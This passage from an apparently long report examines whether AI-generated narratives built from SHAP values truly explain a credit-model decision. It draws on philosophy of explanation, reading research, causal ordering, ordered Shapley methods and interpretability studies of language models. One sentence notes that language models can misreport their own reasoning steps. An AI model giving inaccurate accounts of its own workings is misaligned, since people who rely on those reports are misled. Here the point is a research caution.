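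This defence may work for history, but it does not apply to the loan. The outcome is a program's output for certain inputs. Anyone who has the forest can run it again on those inputs and get the same result, whether a narrative, a description or a bar chart accompanies it.

### Whether a description can explain

If narrative form alone does not make a text an explanation, some descriptions may be explanations too. Cedro and Martens, however, conclude that descriptions are not a type of explanation at all. They cite Herbert Simon (2000), the economist and AI pioneer, for the distinction between describing how something behaves and explaining why it behaves "in this particular way". Hempel and Oppenheim had made a similar distinction in 1948 between the questions "what?" and "why?", and wrote that science tries to go beyond "mere description".

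Taken strictly, this contrast makes "descriptive explanation" a contradiction in terms, but Cedro and Martens use the phrase throughout their paper. Simon's wording only modestly supports the strict reading, because he is reporting a common usage when he writes that descriptions "are often distinguished" from explanations in this way. Norris and colleagues cite the same contrast but list descriptive explanation as one kind of explanation among several. Kepler's laws, for example, resolve one sort of puzzlement by describing the shape of the planets' orbits and how their motion relates to time, while Newton's gravity resolves another by giving the cause of the motion.

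A mere description of the loan case might state only the applicant's details and the prediction of good credit risk. A description closer to Kepler's laws might report how the forest's score varies with age over many applicants. The XAI Description goes further and states that her age moved the output by −0.12. Together with the other values, this answers why she got this score and not the average one. It is a claim about what made a difference, and it could be false.

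By Simon's contrast, the list of SHAP values counts as an explanation, although a thin one, since it does not show why the forest treats 22 as a favourable age. The narrative does not show this either. All its information about what moved the output comes from the same five numbers, and the words "as a result" add nothing to them. The strict reading was supposed to separate the two texts, but it classifies both as explanations.

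The phrase "descriptive explanation" makes better sense if "descriptive" refers to the form of the text, which states the relevant factors one at a time and leaves the reader to combine them. This fits the way Cedro and Martens use the phrase, but it means they can no longer claim that descriptions give only the "what" and narratives the "why". They can still argue that a narrative makes the "why" easier to grasp, since it puts the direction of each effect into words and states which side prevailed. This more modest claim depends on how readers respond.

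### Looking for events in a loan decision

Salmon's condition requires causally relevant events, but most of the factors in the loan narrative are not events. The applicant was 22, female and a tenant both before and after the model ran, so these are standing conditions. The credit amount and loan purpose are details of a single event, her application.

Standing conditions can help explain an outcome. Gilbert Ryle pointed out that we can explain why a window broke by saying that a stone hit it or that the glass was brittle, and Hempel added that each answer needs the other. Carroll, quoted by Velleman, also allows that narratives can explain "why certain standing conditions were important". The brittleness of the glass matters in the story because a stone hits the window. In the loan case, the application corresponds to the stone, and it gave the model all the inputs at once. There was therefore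 one event, one output, and several conditions on which the output depended. Those conditions may depend on one another in some order, as Simon's theory of causal ordering describes, but that order is not a series of events leading up to the rating.

SHAP values measure the difference between the model's average prediction and the applicant's own score. The narrative makes this difference read like a change of the kind Danto described, with the average as the earlier state and her score as the later one. But the applicant never had the average score. It is an average over other cases, and nothing happened to move her away from it.

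A prediction is more like the cannonball. The trained forest is a fixed rule that covers every applicant, and her rating can be calculated from that rule and her inputs alone. So a complete explanation on Hempel's deductive pattern exists, but it may run through a hundred trees or more, too many for anyone to take in. That is a good reason to want a shorter explanation, but Norris and colleagues give a different reason for wanting a narrative one, which is that the outcome was unique and depended on a particular series of earlier events.

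The model's history includes events of that kind. In the 1970s people in Germany took out loans, and some failed to repay them. Someone chose which cases to record and which facts about them. Much later, a program trained the forest's trees on random samples of those cases. Something in that history explains why being 22 counted in this applicant's favour, and an account of it could be a genuine narrative explanation, with chance events in sampling among the causes. It would explain how the forest came to have its rule, and it would explain her rating only through that rule. But a language model cannot work out this history from a table of her SHAP values and a description of the dataset.

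## The case for drawing on the social sciences

Cedro and Martens also argue for XAI Narratives from research on how people explain things to one another and how they read. Put in order, the argument has four steps:

1. Explanations of predictions exist for the people who receive them.
2. People understand an outcome through an account that connects its causes.
3. Most explanations that software generates are lists of features.
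4. Explanations should therefore be narratives, and researchers should measure how narrative they are.

The research supports the first two steps fairly well but the conclusion less well, because a text can suit its readers and connect causes without being a narrative.

### Who receives the explanation

The people who know a model best are often poor judges of what an outsider will find useful. Miller compares this to inmates running the asylum in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). He surveyed more than 250 social-science publications on explanation and concluded that most AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. Cedro and Martens present their work as a continuation of his.

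But recipients differ, and the sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *Why?* (2006) that people fit the reasons they give to their relationship with the person asking. He distinguished four kinds of reason, which the last column below applies to the loan.

| Kind of reason | Audience | Basis | What a bank might offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention | General | An accepted formula | "Your application met our criteria." |
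| Story | General | Cause and effect | "The amount counted against you, but your age and housing made up for it." |
| Code | Specialist | A rule | "The score is within the limit in our lending policy." |
| Technical account | Specialist | Cause and effect | The SHAP values and the base value |

Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, also sort explanations by audience. They argue that developers need faithful, detailed explanations and auditors need structured ones that fit regulatory standards. They match SHAP and similar methods to these two groups. For customers and patients they suggest counterfactuals, which could show the applicant what loan amount would have changed her rating.

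This is a serious objection to writing narratives for everyone. An engineer who suspects that the forest relies too heavily on age needs the figure of −0.12. An auditor who compares hundreds of applicants needs the same figures in the same layout each time. Only the description gives those figures, so the argument holds at most for lay readers.

Tilly also observed that everyday stories can mislead those readers, because they keep to a few actors and actions and play down effects that are gradual, indirect or simultaneous. The model receives all the loan features at once, so stories tend to distort their effects. Tilly wanted specialists to tell the public "superior stories", which simplify a great deal but contain nothing false by the standards of the technical account. The loan narrative comes close to meeting this standard, but it adds an order of events that the SHAP values don't contain.

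Explanations written for recipients must do more than satisfy them. In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues had someone ask to jump the queue for a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if they heard no reason, 94% if the person claimed to be in a rush, and 93% if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which told them nothing. When the person had twenty pages, the empty reason worked no better than none. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) applies this research to AI and warns that people notice a missing explanation but may accept a *placebic* one, which has the form of an explanation but no content.

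A loan applicant has more at stake than someone in a photocopier queue, so she may read the text more carefully, but she may still have little to check it against. Jean and Le Pera (2025), in *Bridging Human Cognition and AI*, count credit scoring among the tasks in which users often can't tell whether the model's output is right.

### Which causes people choose

According to Miller, explanations are *contrastive*. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, which he calls the *foil*. He imagines software that labels pictures of spiders and insects. If a user asks why a picture was labelled a spider and not a beetle, the explanation is that the animal has eight legs, while beetles have six. If the user asks why another was labelled a fly and not a beetle, the explanation has to use a different feature, because both have six legs. In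 Miller's simplified scheme, that feature is the number of eyes, since a fly has five and a beetle has two.

Explanations are also *selective*. The psychologist Denis Hilton drew a causal diagram of a story about a fatal car crash, and although the story was only a few paragraphs long, the diagram had more than 20 events and 30 causes. People usually pick one or two causes when they explain an event, and they favour abnormal ones. For example, the space shuttle *Challenger* would not have exploded in 1986 without both faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere, but the seals are the better explanation because oxygen is present at every shuttle launch.

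In an experiment covered in Miller's review, Chin-Parker and Cantelon showed people robots from different categories and asked some to describe the robots and others to explain why a robot belonged to its category. Those who described the robots mentioned more features, while those who explained focused on the features that set the categories apart. The two loan texts, by contrast, both mention the same five features.

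Miller adds that people find statistics unsatisfying unless they are also told the cause behind them. If the bank told the applicant that most 22-year-olds get a good rating, she would still wonder why. This is a reason for explanations to state causes in words.

These findings favour a short answer, such as "The model rated you a good risk and not a bad one mainly because you are 22." That sentence has a foil and selects one cause. It contains no statistics and has little narrative.

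People have further preferences when causes form a chain. Hilton, McClure and Sutton (2010), in *Selecting explanations from causal chains*, found that people tend to pick the most recent cause when the events are physical, but trace the outcome back to an earlier cause if it is a human action. For example, if a storm breaks a branch and the branch cuts a power line, people would tend to blame the branch for the blackout, but if someone had sawn through the branch, they would tend to blame that person.

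The same team had earlier run four experiments on outcomes such as forest fires. In *Judgments of voluntary and physical causes in causal chains* (McClure, Hilton and Sutton, 2007), they reported that people judged voluntary actions to be better explanations than physical causes. How much a cause raised the probability of the outcome generally did not predict this preference. The preference depended more on how much people thought society could control each kind of cause.

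SHAP values rank features by their effect on the score, so the cause that a reader cares about most may rank low. The applicant chose the amount and purpose of her loan but not her age or sex. Someone had earlier decided to let the model use age and sex, and an applicant might well regard that decision as the real explanation, but neither loan text includes it. The model is the only actor in the narrative, so readers who look for a voluntary action may attribute one to the model.

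Adding detail to an explanation can make it more convincing but less likely to be true. Leddo and colleagues, whose work Miller reviews, asked people to rate possible reasons why Fred went to a restaurant. People thought it more likely that he was hungry and had money in his pocket than that he was hungry, although two facts together can't be more probable than one of them alone. A language model that adds a plausible reason to a SHAP value could mislead readers in the same way.

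### Stories, arguments and readers

The argument for narratives also depends on the claim that people understand causes better when a text connects them. The best-known version of this idea comes from the psychologist Jerome Bruner, who distinguished two modes of thought in *Actual Minds, Possible Worlds* (1986). In the *paradigmatic* mode, typical of science and logic, people sort things into categories and look for rules that hold everywhere. In the *narrative* mode, they consider what particular people intended and did, and what happened as a result. Bruner pointed out that the word "then" works differently in each mode. "If x, then y" states a rule, while "The king died, and then the queen died" leads the reader to look for a link between the two events, such as grief or murder.

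SHAP values belong to Bruner's paradigmatic mode, since the same formula produces them for any model and any applicant. A story presents them in his narrative mode. Bruner held that arguments convince people of their truth, while stories convince them of their lifelikeness. This complicates using his work to support XAI Narratives. If he is right, readers will tend to ask whether the story is believable, when they need to know whether it describes how the model worked.

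Research on reading offers more specific evidence. As people read, they build a *situation model*, a mental representation of what the text is about rather than its wording. Tom Trabasso and Paul van den Broek proposed in 1985 that readers represent the events of a story as a network of causes. They linked two events if, in the circumstances of the story, the later one would not have happened without the earlier one. People remembered an event better and judged it more important if it had many causal links, or if it lay on the causal chain from the story's opening to its outcome. Later experiments, which van den Broek, Linzie and colleagues (2000) summarise, showed that readers' attention follows the causal connections among events. The stronger the causal relation between two statements, the more readily one brings the other to mind.

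This is good evidence that causal links matter to people who read stories, but the benefit comes from events that depend on one another. In the loan case, the SHAP values link each feature to the rating but not to the other features. A writer can add words that suggest a causal chain, and researchers have studied the effect of such words separately.

### What connectives do

*Connectives* are words that show how one clause or sentence relates to another. Cain and Nash (2011) give the example "Charlie was late for work because he took the bus". Replacing "because" with "so" makes the bus ride the result of his lateness. *Additive* connectives such as "also" introduce further information, and *adversative* ones such as "but" signal a contrast.

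Cedro and Martens ask writers of XAI Narratives to use explicit connectives. They cite Murray (1997), *Connectives and narrative text*, for evidence that connectives can shorten reading time and improve memory and comprehension. Murray is summarising other researchers' studies, however, and points out that their findings conflict. Murray's own hypothesis is that some connectives help more than others, because readers assume that each sentence will continue from the one before. A connective that confirms this assumption therefore adds little, while "but" prepares readers for a change in direction.

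In the first of three experiments, 44 students each wrote continuations for a set of sentences. When Murray gave them no connective to start from, about three-quarters of the continuations added information or stated a result, and only a quarter introduced a contrast. This fits the idea that people expect continuity.

The second experiment used misplaced connectives. For example, "However" joined a sentence about Manny telling his staff of a garage sale to one about his arranging for flyers. Murray timed how long 45 students took to read the second sentence of each pair. A 1994 study had already done the same with connectives that fitted. The table compares the reading times for both kinds of connective with those without a connective.

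| Connective | Fitting (1994) | Misplaced (1997) |
|---|---|---|
| Additive ("also") | 152 ms slower | 185 ms slower |
| Causal ("so") | 103 ms slower | 171 ms slower |
| Adversative ("but") | 173 ms faster | 415 ms slower |

The 1994 study found that markers of discontinuity helped more than markers of continuity. The 1997 experiment supported the hypothesis indirectly, since it showed that markers of discontinuity also do more harm when misplaced. The delay from misplaced causal connectives was only marginally significant. Murray writes that adversative connectives improved memory too, but the averages in the paper are the same with and without them, at 7.3 items out of 10.

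In the third experiment, students rated how sensibly the second sentence followed from the first. When the sentences described a cause and its effect, a misplaced adversative lowered the average rating from 4.3 to 3.4 out of 5. Misplaced causal connectives made no significant difference.

Other studies have found that causal connectives do help. Murray cites two in which both causal and adversative connectives shortened reading time. *From implicit to explicit*, a reading experiment with French words for "so", "then" and "and", also found that connectives make texts easier to process. Overall, signalling a contrast seems to help, and signalling a cause seems to help in some conditions.

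In the loan case, the credit amount and the applicant's age have opposite effects on the prediction. The narrative marks this contrast with "against this starting point", while the description leaves the reader to notice a change from plus to minus. This is a real advantage for the narrative, but the description could gain much of it by stating the direction of each effect and adding a single "but". The narrative's other links, such as "building on that shift" and "as a result", signal continuity, which brought no benefit in Murray's 1994 study. Such links could also be dangerous, because the ratings in the third experiment suggest that readers may not object to an "as a result" that nothing in the model supports.

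### Turning a story into a diagram

Sociologists can check such links with *event structure analysis*, which David Heise developed in the late 1980s along with a computer program called ETHNO. Larry Griffin used the method in 1993 to study a 1930 lynching in Mississippi. The analyst enters the events of a story in order, and the program prompts the analyst to decide, in effect, whether each event could have happened without the earlier ones. If an event required an earlier one, an arrow connects the two in a diagram. The program only keeps the answers consistent. The analyst has to justify every arrow from the evidence or from general knowledge, and a critic can challenge the arrows one at a time.

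Take the phrase "building on that shift", which links the applicant's housing to her age in the loan narrative. Did the effect of renting need the effect of age? Strictly, the method applies to events, and these are standing conditions. But anyone with access to the forest can ask a similar question by changing the inputs. Suppose the forest gave these scores for bad risk to four versions of the applicant (the numbers are invented):

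| | Rents | Owns |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Aged 45 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

Renting lowers the score by 0.04 at either age. The effect of housing doesn't depend on age, so the diagram should have no arrow between them.

Now suppose that the 45-year-old owner scores 0.42 instead of 0.46. Renting then lowers the score only for the younger applicant, so its effect depends on age. Part of the effect of age also depends on renting, because being 22 lowers the score by 0.12 for a renter but by only 0.08 for an owner. This difference of 0.04 would support an arrow from age to housing or from housing to age, so it gives no reason to put age first. The applicant's five SHAP values can't show which set of scores is closer to the truth, because SHAP divides joint effects among the features.

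If no feature's effect depends on another's, the diagram has an arrow from each feature to the rating and none between features. This resembles a type of causal chain that Miller takes from Hilton, in which the order of events doesn't matter. For example, two people each flip a coin and win if both coins land heads. The wording of the loan narrative instead suggests what Hilton calls an *unfolding* chain, as when a switch sends current to a lamp and the current lights it.

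### From lists to narratives

Cedro and Martens write that the vast majority of existing methods produce descriptions. That is fair for the template-based systems, though XAIstories has generated stories since 2023. Other researchers have tried to apply Miller's findings without making narrative the goal. The system in *From Feature Importance to Natural Language Explanations Using LLMs with RAG* (2024) is designed to produce explanations that are social, causal, selective and contrastive. Cedro and Martens object that its evaluation mainly counts cue words, so a greeting such as "hello" raises a text's score for being social. A similar objection applies to some of their own measures, which count connectives and causal phrases.

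Even if most explanations are lists, narrative may not be the remedy. A list can fail because it includes too much, or because a plus sign doesn't show which outcome a feature makes more likely. A short contrastive sentence would solve both problems. Plain exposition can also connect causes without telling a story, as in the account of how salt dissolves.

Miller's finding that explanations are *social* leads further from narrative. He treats explanation as an exchange in which the explainer takes account of what the other person already believes. In his imagined dialogue, a user asks why a picture shows a spider, then how the software knows that it has eight legs, then how it knows that spiders have eight, and finally why the answer wasn't an octopus. Each reply is only about a sentence long. Some researchers go further, arguing that the two parties decide together what needs explaining,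 so nobody can fix the question in advance. The loan applicant might start by asking why she got a good rating, learn that her sex counted, and then want to know whether that was legal.

*Mind the Gap!* (2023) applies the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's theory of communication to explainable AI. In that theory, communication includes the recipient's understanding as well as the message, so even a well-written text is only part of an explanation.

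Cedro and Martens use measures that score a single text and ignore what the reader asked, though they could reply that conversations also consist of texts and that an opening narrative gives the applicant something to ask about. By their definitions, TalkToModel's sentence about the loan is a description, even though TalkToModel is the only dialogue system in their comparison and its users can follow any answer with another question.

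Others doubt that the social sciences have helped much. Bollaert and Coppin (2024), in *Vers l'XAI sémantique*, divide the field into a first wave, which produced explanations mainly for technical teams, and a second, from about 2018, which turned to the social sciences. They conclude that the second wave has produced some encouraging results, but less than people hoped. They base this on a reading of the literature and don't measure the effect of either wave.

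One of their reasons is that the available tools were not interactive enough, a problem that newer language models have eased. Another reason, which is harder to address, is that models learn correlations, and attribution methods show which inputs counted but not whether the correlation is causal. The user has to take what Bollaert and Coppin call the last step. They imagine a system that watches for people-smuggling at sea and flags a fishing boat that has switched off its identification signal. An attribution would show the operator that the missing signal counted toward the alert. The operator also needs to know that the boat switched off its signal outside any known fishing ground, possibly to avoid coastal radar.

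The last step for the loan applicant would be to learn why being 22 makes someone a better risk. XAIstories has a language model guess at such reasons. Bollaert and Coppin would have experts build meaningful concepts into the prediction model, so that an explanation could draw on the concepts the model had used. They illustrate the idea with the smuggling scenario but do not test it.

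## Causal order and the sequence a story about a model can follow

Herbert Simon's 1953 theory of causal ordering defines an order among the factors in a model. This order helps show which sequence, if any, a story about a prediction could truthfully follow.

### Solving for one variable before another

Simon started from sets of equations like those economists use to model markets, and asked which variables one can solve for before others. Druzdzel and Simon (2013), in *Causality in Bayesian Belief Networks*, illustrate the procedure with three variables: the percentage of drivers who are drunk (*d*), the frequency of accidents (*a*), and the share of people involved in accidents who die (*m*).

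d = e₁

a + C₁d = e₂

m + C₂a = e₃

C₁ and C₂ are constants, and the *e* terms stand for everything the model leaves out. With invented numbers, the equations might be d = 4, a − 5d = 10 and m − 0.1a = 2. The first has only one unknown, so it can be solved without the others. Putting d = 4 into the second gives a = 30, and putting a = 30 into the third gives m = 5. The causal order is therefore drunk drivers, accidents, deaths.

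In larger models, the method is to solve the smallest groups of equations that have as many unknowns as equations, substitute the results into the remaining equations, and repeat. A variable's place in the causal order is the step at which it can be solved for. The order depends only on which variables appear in which equations, not on the size of the constants.

Some variables share a place in the causal order. Hoover (2006), in *Causality in Economics and Econometrics*, gives the example of milk. Supply depends on the price of milk and the price of alfalfa, which farmers feed their cows. Demand depends on the price of milk and the temperature, since people want more ice cream in hot weather. Neither equation gives the price of milk without the quantity, so one has to solve for the two together, after the price of alfalfa and the temperature. For this reason, *Conditional independences and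 causal relations implied by sets of equations* (2020), which restates Simon's procedure in terms of graphs, describes its result as an ordering of clusters of variables.

For the order to be causal, Druzdzel and Simon require each equation to be *structural*, meaning that it describes a single mechanism in the world, such as the effect of alcohol on driving. Algebra alone isn't enough, because equations with the same solutions can give different orders or none. For example, replacing the first road equation with the sum of the first and the third, which is m + C₂a + d = e₁ + e₃, leaves the solutions unchanged. But every equation now has at least two unknowns and no smaller group can be solved on its own, so the procedure finds no order. No formal test can show that an equation is structural, so the modeller has to argue for it from theory, observation or knowledge of the laws and institutions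 involved.

A structural model can predict what happens when someone changes the system. If a government makes seat belts compulsory, a term for belt use enters the equation for deaths. The model then predicts a change in deaths but none in drinking or accidents. In the rewritten model, deaths appear in two equations, and nothing shows which of them the new law should alter.

Data can't settle the direction either. Hoover shows that a model in which X determines Y can be turned into one in which Y determines X, and that both fit the data equally well. Simon proposed using experiments, controlled or natural, to find the direction. If a police campaign against drunk driving reduced accidents, and better road surfaces reduced accidents without changing drinking, that would be evidence that the causal order runs from drinking to accidents.

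Causal order is different from temporal order, and the road equations have no dates in them. The philosopher David Hume held that a cause comes before its effect in time, but Simon, as Hoover notes, didn't use time to tell causes from effects.

A writer can begin anywhere in the causal order, provided the wording shows correctly what depends on what. For example, "Fewer people died because there were fewer accidents, and there were fewer accidents because fewer people drove drunk" goes backwards from effect to cause, and it could still be true.

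### SHAP values average over every order

SHAP values come from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. Imagine that the players join one at a time. Each gets credit for the change in winnings when he or she joins, and the Shapley value is the average of that credit over all the orders in which the team could assemble. For a model, the features are the players. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, give a formula that in simpler notation reads:

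φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(feature i and those before it) − v(those before it)]

Here φᵢ is the value for feature *i*, and the sum runs over all n! orders of the *n* features (for five features, 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120). The function *v* gives the model's average output when the features in the brackets are fixed and the others vary.

A hypothetical model has two features, A and B. Its output is 0 when neither is fixed, 10 when only A is fixed, 0 when only B is fixed, and 30 when both are fixed.

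| Order of adding | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 10 | 20 |
| B, then A | 30 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 20 | 10 |

Every row adds up to 30. The pair 20 and 10 is the average of the two orders. Neither order produces that pair on its own, and the average doesn't show which feature came first.

The same applies to the loan example. If the forest had only the five features in the example, the credit amount and the applicant's sex would each come first in 24 of the 120 orders. The phrase "It starts by looking at the requested credit amount", from Cedro and Martens, therefore does not describe a sequence in the attribution.

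### Attributions that respect an order

Since 2019, several groups have tried to put causal order back into Shapley values. They changed the standard values, which are the only ones that satisfy four conditions. The credits must add up to the total (*efficiency*). The credits for a weighted sum of models must equal the same weighted sum of each model's credits (*linearity*). A feature that never changes the output gets no credit (*nullity*). Two features get equal credit if they make the same difference no matter which other features are fixed (*symmetry*).

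Frye and colleagues dropped symmetry. When one feature fully determines another, the two carry the same information, so symmetry requires them to share credit equally, even if a user would rather credit the cause. *Asymmetric Shapley values* use the formula above but weight the orders unequally. The version that favours root causes includes only orders in which known causes come before their effects. The version that favours immediate causes puts effects first.

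In the two-feature case, if A is a cause of B, the only order left is A and then B. A now gets 10, which is what it contributes before B is fixed, and B gets 20, which is what it adds once A is fixed. This reverses the ranking, although the model and its four outputs are the same as before.

Someone has to supply the causal order for the method, but a rough order is enough. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on American census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, such as education and marital status, and left the order within each group open. Only one in 495 of the possible orders meets this restriction. Sex had a fairly small ordinary value but the largest asymmetric one, accounting for about 3 percentage points of the model's 85% accuracy. (Always guessing the more common class would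 score 76%.) The increase came from the information a person's sex gives about later features, including marital status, occupation and weekly hours.

Such a result also depends on how well we estimate which feature values occur together. A simpler calculation fills in the features that aren't held fixed with random values, and may give the model impossible combinations, such as a husband who has never married. Frye and colleagues avoid this by filling them in with values that fit the fixed ones.

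Giving up symmetry means that a causal link with no effect can change the explanation, as *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) shows with a small example. A network outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and otherwise 0. When the output is 1, each input has an ordinary Shapley value of ¼. If a user declares that the first input comes before the second, but with a causal effect of zero strength, the asymmetric values become 0 and ½, even though the model and the data have not changed.

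*Causal Shapley values* keep the average over all orders but redefine "fixing" a feature as intervening on it, as an experimenter would. Setting a cause changes what one should expect of its effects, while setting an effect leaves its causes unchanged. Each feature's credit then splits into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through other features.

Heskes and colleagues use bicycle rentals to compare the methods. Season affects temperature, which affects how many people rent bikes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model uses only temperature and predicts 100 more rentals for each additional degree. A typical winter day is 10 degrees below the yearly average, and today, a mild winter day, is only 2 degrees below. The model therefore predicts 200 fewer rentals than average for today.

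| Method | Credit to season | Credit to temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley values, features treated as independent | 0 | −200 |
| Asymmetric, root cause first | −1,000 | +800 |
| Causal | −500 | +300 |

All three rows add up to −200, but they support different stories. A writer using the first row could report only that cold weather lowered the prediction. With either of the other rows, the writer could report that winter lowered it and that an unusually warm day partly offset the drop. The causal row averages two cases. The credits are −1,000 and +800 when season is set first, and 0 and −200 when temperature is set first.

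The pattern also appeared in real data from Washington, D.C. Heskes and colleagues picked two days in 2012, 10 October and 3 December. Both were about 13°C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Ordinary values gave nearly the same explanation for both days, based on temperature. The asymmetric values put most of the weight on the season, and the causal values gave weight to both season and temperature.

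Causal Shapley values need more information than a partial order. For features with no known order between them, the user must also state whether they share a hidden cause or influence each other, because the same data could fit either assumption. For example, obesity and sleep apnoea tend to occur together, and a model might use both to predict hours of sleep. If a genetic predisposition causes both, changing a person's weight would not change the apnoea, so obesity should get no credit for effects that pass through apnoea. If each condition worsens the other, obesity should get some of that credit.

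Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, object to both methods. In their example, the season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on, and these affect whether the pavement is wet. A model predicts whether the pavement is slippery, using only the sprinkler and the wetness directly. Treating features as independent gives the season no credit, although a change of season would change the outcome. Asymmetric values give the season all the credit, although turning off the sprinkler would also matter. Causal values divide the credit, so merely adding a feature's effects to the graph can make that feature look less important.

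*Shapley Flow* assigns credit to the causal arrows between features. It starts from a background case, such as an average day, and switches the arrows on one at a time, each passing the new value of a cause to its effect. An arrow's credit is the resulting change in the output, averaged over the permitted sequences. Averaging matters when either of two causes is enough to produce the output. If a model outputs 1 whenever A or B is 1, and both are 1, removing either arrow alone changes nothing, so measuring credit by removing one arrow at a time would wrongly give both zero.

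For the mild winter day, the arrow from season to temperature would carry −1,000, an arrow from the day's other weather to temperature +800, and the arrow from temperature to the prediction −200. Of these methods, this one comes closest to the outline of a story. It is also the most demanding, because the user needs a causal graph of all the features.

Whether these additions improve an explanation depends on what one wants to explain. Heskes and colleagues report an argument by Janzing and others that the inputs to a program are distinct from the features in the world. Typing "own" into the housing field does not change the age field, even if age and home ownership are linked. So if the question is how the program responds to its inputs, treating them as independent is correct, and the season contributes nothing to a model that ignores it. Wang and colleagues reply that one can draw the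 boundary of "the model" around the program alone or around the program and part of the world that produces its inputs.

Both choices are reasonable, but a writer has to tell readers which one applies. These methods calculate values from an order the user supplies, not one they discover inside the model. If that order is wrong, the values will still add up, and a story written from them will repeat the mistake.

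Later software has made the methods easier to run. *shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, computes both asymmetric and causal Shapley values, but the user still has to specify the partial order and, for causal values, mark which groups of features have a hidden common cause.

A plausible causal order for the loan applicant would put age and sex first, since nothing else on the form could cause them. Housing and the purpose of the loan would follow, and then the amount, because the price of a car affects how much someone needs to borrow. The loan narrative nearly reverses this order, beginning with the amount and ending with the car and the applicant's sex.

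### Four sequences a story could follow

If the ranking of SHAP values isn't a sequence, a writer who wants to tell a story has to find another sequence. At least four are possible, and each needs its own evidence.

| Sequence | What the loan story might contain | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the applicant's life | She moved into a rented home, chose a car and applied for a loan | Dated records, or her own account |
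| Causal relations among features | Being young made renting more likely, and the car's price set the amount | Experiments, natural experiments or well-supported background knowledge |
| Steps of the computation | A tree checked the amount and then her age | The program itself, with tests that change one step |
| Training | Young borrowers in the sample repaid, so the trees came to favour 22-year-olds | The training data and random samples, with retraining on altered data |

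The most natural story follows events in the applicant's life, and it is the only one about a person. It explains how she came to have the details on her form. But the five values in the example have no dates, so a language model that wrote such a story from them would be making it up. Even a true account would end when she applied, so it could not show why the forest rated a 22-year-old tenant as it did.

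A story about causal relations among features needs the kind of evidence that Simon asked for. A correlation between age and renting in the loan data would not be enough, because the same data could fit causation in either direction or a common cause. Common sense rules out one direction here, since renting can't change anyone's age. It helps less with housing and loan amount. Tenants may borrow less because they have fewer assets, or low income may explain both renting and smaller loans. As with ordered attributions, a causal relation may also hold in the world without the forest using it.

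Someone with the data could check a story about training by removing the young borrowers who repaid, growing the forest again and seeing whether being 22 still counted in the applicant's favour. This would test causal relevance directly. Growing the forest several times with different random samples would show how much of the result was due to chance. With 1,000 past loans, this takes little time on an ordinary computer, but it is much harder with a large language model. The story would also have fewer steps than one might expect, because a random forest grows its trees independently and their order makes no difference.

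The loan narrative's statement "it starts by looking at the credit amount" could be literally true of the computation, because a tree does start there if its first question concerns the amount. Software can follow the applicant through each tree and record the first question. If 70 trees out of 100 began with the amount, "most of the trees check the amount first" would be a fair report, but the narrative's statement would be misleading if only 12 did.

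SHAP values can't supply this count because they depend only on what the model outputs for different inputs. A tree that tests the amount and then age can give exactly the same outputs as one that tests age first. As with Simon's rewritten equations, steps in a different order give the same results, so one has to inspect the program itself to get the count.

The trees themselves have no such order. In Simon's terms, one can solve for each tree's output separately, but must solve for all of them before solving for the forest's prediction. A story based on these steps would be accurate but rather dull, and would leave out how much each feature mattered.

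### Dallas, Texas, Austin

A clearer case of a real sequence comes from language models. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The correct answer is Austin. A model could have learned to associate Dallas directly with Austin, or it could have first worked out that the state is Texas.

The researchers broke the model's internal activity down into *features*, which in this field means patterns of activity that respond to a recognisable concept (elsewhere in this report, a feature is an input, such as age). They then drew an *attribution graph*, a diagram with arrows showing how strongly the features affect one another and the output. According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, the graph showed the model going from Dallas to Texas, then combining "Texas" with a feature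 for naming a capital to reach Austin.

A graph of this kind is a hypothesis, so the researchers tested it by replacing the internal pattern for Texas with the one for California. They left the question unchanged, and the model answered "Sacramento". If it had gone straight from Dallas to Austin, the swap should have made no difference. In a similar test with the prompt "the opposite of small is", replacing the pattern for antonyms with the one for synonyms changed the answer from "large" to "little".

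These tests serve the same purpose as the seat belt law in the road example. When someone changes one step, the later step changes with it. The later step can't influence the earlier one while the model produces a single word, because the model's layers run in a fixed order. So "the model identified the state as Texas and then gave its capital" describes two steps in their actual order, with the second depending on the first. Asking the model how it reached the answer would not give the same assurance, because language models can misreport their own steps.

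Other researchers have since found the same two steps in a different model, Meta's open Llama 3.1 8B. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced them using 50 questions about state capitals. It worked with single neurons instead of the more abstract features, and used *steering* (turning neurons up or down) to check their effect on the answer. The two-step story simplifies what these neurons do. The group labeled "Dallas" included a neuron that responds mainly to Houston, and one of the neurons promoting "Austin" had to do with words ending in "un". *ADAG* (2026) automated the grouping and description of such parts, and describes the circuit in Llama as recalling the state and then its capital.

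*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (August 2026) reports the largest of these tests on capitals, with 100 questions. The middle step was an American state in half of them and a country in the other half. An automatic procedure found this step in 97 of the questions. Suppressing it made the correct answer less probable, and doubling its strength made the answer more probable, including on questions the model had at first got wrong.

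*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (November 2026) extended the idea to a longer chain and to a model that takes pictures as well as text. The model saw a Canadian flag and had to name the administrative division that contains the country's capital. It answered "Ottawa, Ontario". The researchers then changed the parts of its internal state that represented the country, but kept the flag and the question the same. The answer became "Athens, Attica", so both the city and the region had changed to match the new country. Across 40 such questions, changing the country alone could redirect the final answer, and changing the capital as well gave better control.

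Even here, though, a story with a single line may simplify too much. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) treats such answers as a mixture of two routes, one that goes step by step and one that recalls the answer directly. For the Dallas question, its formula would be roughly:

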